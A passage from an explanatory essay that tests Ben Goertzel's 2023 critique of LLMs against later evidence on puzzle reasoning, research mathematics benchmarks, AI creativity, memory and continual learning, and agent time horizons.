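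Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had measured the wrong thing. The paper credits the chatbot Claude Opus with most of the writing. Some of the river puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot bring six or more pairs across under these rules, yet the models lost marks for not solving them. The full list of moves for a large tower also approaches the maximum length of a model's output. In one replication, a model stopped partway and wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

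The objection about impossible puzzles is right. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They add that the models they tested mostly failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

The objection about length is less convincing. Lawsen himself estimates that a model with room for 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but accuracy collapsed at about eight. A model that stopped early to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list. These models instead made illegal moves, usually starting around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

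In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies working together did even worse, because they often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. On solvable river puzzles, however, the model could handle up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The solution is long but repetitive, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

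The length of a solution is thus a poor measure of difficulty, and the Tower of Hanoi and river-crossing puzzles test different abilities. Sinha and colleagues attribute the Tower of Hanoi failures to execution: the models had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out. This fits the finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. But random mistakes at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation, because they would start equally early, on average, regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

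Shojaee and colleagues reject the suggestion that models should solve the puzzles with programs, comparing this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. Their objection is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, because the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably stored. Excluding programs matters less for Goertzel's argument, because he counts the tools as part of an interactive LLM. A person who had to list 1,023 moves by hand would probably make mistakes too, but the Apple study had no human comparison.

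The models in these studies are no longer among the leading ones. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games also required planning. Nobody had given it an algorithm for the games, and repeating a known pattern would not have been enough.

### From school competitions to research problems

Goertzel's most testable prediction is that no variation on transformers will reach the human level in complex reasoning, which he set at PhD research. He wrote that this felt "very intuitively clear" to him, though he left open how far transformers would get. He reported that a simple technique had raised GPT-4's score on MATH, a collection of problems from American school competitions, from 54% to 84%. The technique had the model write a program to check its answer and let it revise the answer if the check failed. He found this promising for practical uses but not for real work in science, economics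 or philosophy. On university-level science problems, the systems of the time still scored no higher than 36%.

Results from the next two years counted against this intuition. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The competition's graders marked Google's answers, while former medallists recruited by OpenAI marked its model's. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours. An olympiad proof can run to several pages, and a single gap can lose most of the marks, so these results also count against the idea that errors must accumulate until a long argument is useless. However, the problems are set for school pupils and are far from research mathematics.

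FrontierMath, a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes much closer to Goertzel's standard. Professional mathematicians wrote its hardest part, Tier 4, at the level of research in their own fields. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. According to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

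The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction cannot account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of them correctly, its true score would have been only about 47%. Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems.

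If Astra is still a variation on the transformer, as the T in GPT suggests, Goertzel's prediction has failed for hard mathematical problems with definite answers. Solving such problems is a large part of a doctorate in mathematics, but a doctorate also includes choosing a question worth years of work. Checking that the models' claimed new results are correct also doesn't establish that they are original.

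His prediction is easier to defend in the other fields he named. The training that produced reasoning models works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. An argument in philosophy or economics also has many steps, but no program can check its conclusion, and even experts may disagree about which step is wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore gets much less usable feedback in those fields, and a high score on FrontierMath is weak evidence of how far a model can be trusted in them.

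## Creativity

No program can check whether a poem is good. Goertzel found GPT-4's poems extremely dull and took their banality as a sign that the chatbots of 2023 lacked real inventiveness.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history. A pupil who works out Pythagoras's theorem without help is creative only in the first sense.

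Boden described three ways of reaching such ideas. People combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as John Donne did when he compared a flea to a marriage bed. They explore a style or field and find things its rules allow but nobody has produced, such as a new sonnet. Or they transform the rules, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and so did Arnold Schoenberg when he wrote music without a home key.

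Researchers usually measure something narrower than creativity as a whole. They measure originality by comparing a work with earlier ones, quality by asking judges, and variety by comparing many works from one source with each other. A high score on one measure can come with a low score on another. For example, a random string of words is original but worthless, and someone who tells the same excellent story fifty times offers no variety.

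### A beat poem about failure

Goertzel asked GPT-4 for a poem honouring the beauty of failure in the style of beat poetry, the loose, mostly unrhymed verse of 1950s American writers such as Allen Ginsberg. GPT-4 wrote rhyming four-line stanzas about neon dreams and a wailing saxophone. He asked for a poem without rhymes, and it rhymed "sway" with "clay" and "truth" with "youth". When he asked for no stanzas, it again wrote in groups of four lines. Asking for fewer clichés made no difference. All three poems he printed address "sweet failure" and mention a "tapestry".

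Goertzel compares them with Ginsberg's "Ode to Failure", in which Prospero throws his wand into the sea and Ginsberg worries about his blood pressure and admits that he never dissolved any plutonium. Ginsberg's images are tied to particular people, unlike GPT-4's, which would suit almost any hardship. Goertzel does not consider the ode one of Ginsberg's best poems, but he finds much more "heart, soul and inventiveness" in it than in GPT-4's work.

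The difference is easy to see, but the evidence is one writer's judgement of a few outputs, and he knew who had written each one. He also compared GPT-4 with a famous poet, though he grants that most people can't imitate poetic styles nearly as well as it does. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published a blind comparison. More than 1,600 people, most of them not poetry experts, read poems by well-known poets, including Ginsberg, mixed with GPT-3.5's imitations. They identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group generally rated the imitations higher, perhaps because the imitations were easier to understand. These results are evidence about popular taste more than about originality, but they show that opinions of AI poetry depend heavily on who is judging it.

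Goertzel's colleague Alexey Potapov suggested a harder test, which is to work out how a spacecraft can gain speed by flying past a planet. The spacecraft leaves as fast as it arrived relative to the planet, but the planet's gravity bends its path towards the planet's direction of motion, so it travels faster relative to the Sun. Someone who understood spaceships and gravity could work this out, but Potapov predicted that LLMs and image generators could not unless their training data contained examples. An image generator can draw a "cat dragon" by mixing visual features of cats and dragons, but no mixture of pictures of planets and spaceships explains the manoeuvre. Both cases are combinations in Boden's sense, but the second requires understanding how the parts work. Potapov did not report testing his prediction, and an ordinary LLM could not be tested fairly, because spacecraft have used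 this manoeuvre since the 1970s and many texts describe it.

### Why the poems were banal

Goertzel thinks that banality and hallucination "emanate from the same source". Predicting the most probable continuation of a text is, in his view, an awkward way to produce text that is true or beautiful. But a chatbot samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, and the temperature setting $T$ changes a token's probability $p_i$ to

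$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that after "Time is a" a model gives a probability of 0.7 to *river*, 0.2 to *thief* and 0.1 to *weaver*. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. At a temperature of 1 they stay the same, so a model that had learned its training text perfectly would produce striking phrases as often as that text does. From prediction alone, we would therefore expect average poetry with occasional surprises, rather than three tapestries in a row. Raising the temperature adds variety, but it helps wrong words as much as striking ones and never moves a better word ahead of a more probable one.

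Goertzel's own experiments also count against his explanation. For his rock band, he trained small transformers on the work of writers such as Philip K. Dick, and they produced lines like "Instead, it will radiate out like a wasp." He considered the output imitative but much livelier than GPT-4's verse. When he asked GPT-4 to tidy up similar text, it returned what he called "self-help-book drivel". The small models were transformers too, so the transformer design doesn't make banality unavoidable.

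A rival explanation blames the later training on human feedback. Developers usually reward answers that people like while penalising the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. In theory, the best result of this trade-off is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose two metaphors start out equally likely and raters slightly prefer one, which earns 1 point more. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model chooses the favourite 88% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.2, over 99% of the time. A mild preference among raters thus becomes almost the only answer. If most raters share the taste of Porter and Machery's readers, that answer will be simple, familiar verse.

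In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained only to imitate human-written answers with models also trained on feedback. They measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt varied. The feedback-trained models performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their answers varied much less. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of this training method, likewise describes such models' output as skewed towards more likely answers.

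Training on human feedback made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA but narrowed the output of the models Kirk tested. If banality and hallucination had a single source, a change that reduced one should usually reduce the other, so these results suggest that the two faults have partly separate causes and that companies could make chatbots less banal without replacing the transformer. The comparison is not conclusive because the results come from different models.

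### Better stories that were more alike

In an experiment published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then judged the stories without knowing how they had been written. Access to five ideas raised the ratings for novelty by 8.1% and for usefulness, which included whether the story was fit to publish, by 9%. The writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity gained the most. However, the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another.

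*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different companies also give similar answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If so, switching to another company's chatbot would give a user few new ideas.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They labelled what each answer compared time to and applied several statistical methods, all of which contradicted the two clusters. They also objected to the baseline, which was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, because two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor about time resembles a recipe. Some sameness remained after they allowed for this, and they don't claim to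 have settled whether the hivemind is real. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, although the original paper had concluded that only changes in training would be enough. Doshi and Hauser's result is less open to the objection about baselines, because they compared the AI-assisted stories with stories people had written alone on the same topics.

### Research ideas, before and after the work

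In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested whether an LLM could propose research ideas as original as those of experts. Their system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of several topics in language processing, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. It ranked these in a tournament. Specialists who did not know where the ideas came from rated the LLM's best ideas as more novel than the experts', at 5.6 against 4.8 on a ten-point scale.

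In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from the LLM and some from experts. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. The table shows the changes in average scores that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports.

| Measure | LLM's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
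| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments were run, reviewers expected the LLM's ideas to be more effective than the humans' ideas, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83. Afterwards the LLM's ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the experiments will turn out, and they were evidently too optimistic about the LLM's proposals. This makes studies that judge only the proposals hard to trust. The models are from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about what later systems can do.

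### Open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is a stricter test, because a solution must be correct and cannot already be in the training data. But people can easily mistake a solved problem for an unsolved one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. According to SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

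Seven months later an OpenAI model solved a problem that really was open. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that if the largest possible number is written as $n^{1+\delta}$, then $\delta$ shrinks to zero as points are added. The model disproved this by finding arrangements for which $\delta$ stays above a fixed positive value, later put at 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof to nine mathematicians for checking, they published a paper about it, and one of them, Tim Gowers, called the proof "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

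Companies choose which successes to announce, so such cases don't show how often a model fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that measures this. Bloom chose 68 open problems whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect scores on problems with known answers, solved two of the 68. Four other leading models solved none.

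With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The score is low partly because translating a proof into Lean takes so much work. The proof about unit distances was 18 pages in ordinary language and took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

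### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* that this result would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

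The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the rest. Some manuscripts are also very hard to read, and a mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) would have thrown one "straight into the bin" as a journal editor.

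A person still has to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs.

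Some of the October results are now better supported. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of Bloom's 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release. Mathematicians have yet to judge most of the other manuscripts. Even if a large share of them fail, it is no longer plausible that LLMs can only repeat mathematics people have already done.

### Who found the enzyme

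Biology has no equivalent of Lean, and it can be hard to tell who had an idea first. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its researchers had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, and one noticed an unusual repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues on Anthropic's team, argues that ordinary software would miss such a pattern because it searches only for features someone has listed in advance.

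Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate in Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". His group had worked on it for four years, and he had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. Anthropic denies training on users' transcripts, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks a likelier explanation is that people guided the search more than the announcement implied.

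If Mestre is right about the overlap, the finding was not new in Boden's historical sense, but it could still have been new to Claude if his material never reached the model. Outsiders can't check whether it did. The value of the finding is also uncertain, because when Anthropic's researchers announced it, they had not determined what the sequences do, and no peer-reviewed journal had published the work.

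### Whether a model has changed the rules

Potapov's prediction now looks wrong, at least for mathematics. A proof that joins two fields works only if their ideas fit together logically, and a mixture of surface features would not pass Lean's checks. Quanta Magazine reported that one AI solution in 2026 used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Other results may be less original than they seemed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But human mathematicians build on recent papers too, and a proof can be creative even if the ideas it combines are not new.

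All of this is combining or exploring in Boden's sense. There is much less evidence that models can transform a field, partly because the tests don't reward it. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only a proof or disproof of a statement fixed in advance, so a model that replaced the question with a better one would score nothing. Transformations also take time to recognise. Mathematicians took decades to accept geometry without Euclid's assumption about parallels, and the October manuscripts are only weeks old. Most human researchers never transform their fields, so the lack of a clear case doesn't place these models below an ordinary mathematician.

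Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model also posed some of the questions it answered, because those questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae. Choosing a fruitful question is closer to changing a field than answering someone else's, even if OpenAI gave the model its goal. But a model could also generate thousands of questions and keep the few it managed to answer, and OpenAI has not published the prompts that would help show whether this one did.

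## Memory, learning after training, and goals

To choose a mathematical question and work on it for years, a mathematician has to write proofs, remember which approaches failed months earlier, improve with practice, and stay committed to the problem when nobody is asking about it. Goertzel argued that the chatbots of 2023 lacked the memory and goals for this kind of work, and he used a model from cognitive science to identify what was missing.

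### The Standard Model of the Mind

John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Standard Model of the Mind in 2017 to record what researchers who build computer models of human thinking already agreed on. In this model, the mind consists of modules that work in parallel. Working memory holds whatever the person is currently dealing with, and the other modules communicate through it. Declarative memory stores facts and concepts for the long term. Procedural memory stores skills as rules that link situations to actions. Perception puts information into working memory, and motor control turns instructions from working memory into movement.

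The modules work together in a loop called the cognitive cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in people. In each cycle, procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects a single act. Suppose someone is making tea and hears the kettle switch off. One cycle might direct attention to the empty cup, the next might search declarative memory for where the tea is, and a later one might start the hand moving. Long sequences of cycles produce planning and the understanding of other people, so the model has no special modules for these abilities. Learning happens throughout, as a side effect of acting.

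A chatbot runs a somewhat similar loop, in which a large parallel computation selects a single token, and that token influences the next choice. The main difference is in learning, because the chatbot's weights stay fixed after training.

The model rests on narrower agreement than its name suggests. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom based it mainly on three systems they had worked on themselves. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord object that the model has a glaring omission and that the evidence of convergence does not meet a high enough standard.

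Goertzel compared the chatbots of 2023 with the model and added some abilities of his own choosing.

| Part or ability | Goertzel's judgement of the 2023 systems |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Sophisticated for language, but poorly connected with long-term memory |
| Episodic memory (events in one's own life) | Missing |
| Procedural memory | Missing in the human sense, though they can describe procedures |
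| Reasoning | Good on many short problems, unreliable on longer ones |
| Language | A clear strength |
| Perception | Useful results, but mediocre understanding of images and sound |
| Action | No demonstrated control of complex machines such as humanoid robots |
| Goals | Able to reason about goals, unable to pursue complex ones over time |
| Self-understanding | Extremely limited |
| Understanding of other minds | Very limited |

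The list has no row for general factual knowledge, although declarative memory includes it and GPT-4's was broader than any person's.

The table also mixes two standards: resemblance to the human mind and ability. An AGI as capable as a human has to meet only the second. A program that can search a complete log of its conversations can tell a user what they discussed on 3 March more reliably than a friend could, though the log has little in common with human episodic memory. A missing component is therefore a good reason to suspect a weakness, but confirming it requires testing what the system can do.

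### A workspace nobody designed

A network may also develop something like a missing part during training. Anthropic's researchers reported a possible case in July 2026. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but that a person can reason deliberately with a small share of the information and tell others about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that LLMs contain something that works similarly.

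Their tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a pattern of internal numbers affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). Suppose a pattern makes the word "spider" more likely later on in many different texts. The lens then labels that pattern "spider", even when the current text does not contain the word. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the resulting structure in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary is not entirely independent, because they exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic while the paper was still changing.

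If the finding holds up, ordinary training has produced a structure that many cognitive scientists consider central to human thought, even though the network's designers did not build one in. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a system lacks from its design, as Goertzel does. The workspace does not provide long-term memory, however, because it carries nothing over to a new conversation.

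### Where a chatbot can keep a fact

If a user told a 2023 chatbot that her son couldn't eat hazelnuts, it could leave them out of the next recipe it gave her, because her message was still in the context window. A later conversation started without that message, so the chatbot might suggest a recipe with hazelnuts.

Developers can make the context window longer. In 2023 the standard version of GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens, and within a year Google had a model with a window of a million. Hendrycks and colleagues call relying on longer windows a "contortion", which means using one ability to cover for the lack of another. They argue that long windows are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and do not scale to tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

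The program can also save a note about Leo in an external store. When the user asks a question later, the program turns it into a vector, compares it with the vectors of all the saved notes, and adds the most similar notes to the prompt. A question about Leo's birthday cake will probably bring up the note about his allergy, but a question about what to pack for a school trip to a chocolate factory may not, though a parent would think of the allergy at once. Whoever designs the search has to anticipate what will be relevant.

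Information in the weights does not have to be searched for, because the model uses its weights to produce every answer. A model that had learned about Leo's allergy through training might take it into account for the school trip without a note. But the developer would have to train the model again to add that information.

Notes can store skills as well as facts. In May 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs. Voyager saved each program that worked, such as one for making a wooden pickaxe, along with a description, and could reuse it in longer programs. It found 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier systems, although GPT-4's weights never changed. Voyager therefore had a simple kind of procedural memory several months before Goertzel's paper listed this as missing. The method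 suits skills that someone can write as code much better than skills that people can't put into words, such as judging whether a customer is about to lose patience.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Their tests include asking the model what the user discussed with someone yesterday, and asking it to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. The zero is harsh for GPT-5, since ChatGPT could already save notes about its users and draw on earlier chats. They reply, in effect, that retrieval only looks up facts in a database and cannot replace a memory that combines experiences and changes with them. They suggest a module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

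### Facts that work in one direction

Even when a fact is in the weights, a model may be able to use it in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts in this order, with the description before the name, and worded each one in 30 ways. When tested, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time.

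For facts that the model had learned with the name first, the researchers also compared the probability it gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random one. When the prompt contained only the description, they found no detectable difference, so the problem was not just in the words the model produced.

The researchers also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. For the pairs it got right, the researchers then named the parent and asked for the child. GPT-4 succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have been avoiding questions about private people. Llama models not trained on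 human feedback showed the same gap, though.

Models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Given that A is B, GPT-4 can correctly conclude that B is A, so the problem is in how training stores the fact rather than in the model's logic. When a description comes before a name in the training text, predicting the text from left to right trains the model to produce the name from the description, but not the reverse.

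Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps with text on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM was right about 80% of the time, while Llama scored zero. A modified training method then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed facts. They explain that more data alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts are rare, so even a huge collection of text may contain many of them in only one order.

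The reversal curse is good evidence for Goertzel's view that LLMs store knowledge in fragments. Changing the training reduced the problem, however, so the curse is poor evidence that the transformer is the cause.

### Why the weights stay frozen

The main technical obstacle to updating a model's weights during use is that the same weights store many facts. A network with two weights and output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ shows the problem. Training has set both weights to 1, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 2. Now the network has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Training on this example alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, because $x_2$ is zero. The new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both right answers, but training did not find them because the old example was no longer in the data.

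Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. According to *CLaaS* (2026), earlier work found that it gets worse as language models get larger. One remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Another is to limit how much the weights can change. A low-rank update does this by building the change to a large table of weights from two thin tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical update has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

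O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested how well current methods work when facts arrive one at a time. They trained a small model with 4 billion weights on twenty invented facts in turn, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". Some questions asked for the fact itself. Others required the model to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. (It couldn't, because the cold would melt it.)

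When the researchers taught the model each of twenty facts by repeating one sentence in two formats, it could answer only 1% of the questions about the first nineteen after learning the twentieth. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, including questions, rewordings and consequences, it could answer 46%. This is a large improvement, but a person who forgot more than half of what they had learned after twenty short lessons could not do most jobs well.

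How well the model kept a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a separate test with ten later facts, it retained about 8% to 9% when the later training was repetitive and 44% to 48% when it was varied. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Even when a model trained on repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the sentence stating that fact. Much of the forgetting may therefore be a failure to use information the model still has.

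The model was far smaller than the leading ones, and most of the facts contradicted what it had already learned, which may have made them harder to retain. The researchers work for Baseten, a company that sells AI services. Still, single facts are about the easiest thing for a model to learn continually, and new skills are unlikely to be easier.

Companies have other reasons to keep weights frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses its certification. Safety reviews and other tests apply to one set of weights, so changing the weights makes the results out of date. Millions of people may also share a single model, and if it learned from them, one user's false claim or private information could turn up in another user's answers.

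Some companies do update models after release. In September 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor reported releasing new versions of its text-completion model several times a day, trained on which suggestions users accepted. The model learned what programmers in general prefer in one narrow task, but it did not learn what a particular programmer had told it that morning.

By mid-2026, researchers were treating continual learning as several problems with different solutions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested learning on new subjects, on facts that change over time, and in agents that build up experience across tasks. Compressing the context saved computation but did not make models much better at learning new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use worked best for changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. The paper concludes that some kinds of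 change require updating the weights, while external tools can handle others. So far, Goertzel's criticism of the models' long-term memory has held up better than most of his criticisms of their reasoning.

### Programs, agents and AutoGPT

In 1996 Stan Franklin and Art Graesser distinguished agents from ordinary programs. By their definition, an agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat is an agent because it heats the room whose temperature it measures. A payroll program is not, because its payments don't normally change the data it reads next, and it stops after each run until someone restarts it.

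Goertzel classed the chatbots of 2023 as programs, because they answered a user and then stopped. AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, was an early attempt to turn GPT-4 into an agent. The user gave it a role and a few goals, such as researching waterproof shoes and writing a report on the best brands. The program put the goals into a prompt with a list of commands, which included searching the web, saving a file and running code. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a plan, some criticism of the plan and one command. AutoGPT carried out the command, added the result to the next prompt and called GPT-4 again. Because the prompt soon filled up, the program also saved older results in an external store and retrieved the ones that seemed relevant.

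AutoGPT attracted much attention but rarely finished anything difficult. It often repeated searches or got stuck in a loop, partly because the record of earlier attempts had dropped out of the prompt. A mistake early in the plan affected every later step. AutoGPT was also expensive. Han Xiao of Jina AI calculated that a step which filled GPT-4's context window cost about 29 cents, so a task of 50 such steps cost about $14. He added that AutoGPT could not save a successful series of steps, so it had to work out the same task again, at the same price, the next time.

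Goertzel called such systems "extremely simplistic". He thought that anyone trying to give an LLM a more human-like way of pursuing goals would quickly end up building a broader cognitive architecture, with the LLM as only one part.

### From minutes to days

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how much agents have improved since then. Its researchers collect tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and estimate how long each takes a skilled person, in many cases by timing people. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results:

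$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon $h$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is measured in the person's working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
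|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the one for GPT-5 may be slightly too high. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew at least 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months or faster.

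These estimates are imprecise. When METR first tested GPT-5, on an earlier set of tasks, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about one hour to four and a half hours. The interval for Mythos Preview is also wide, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

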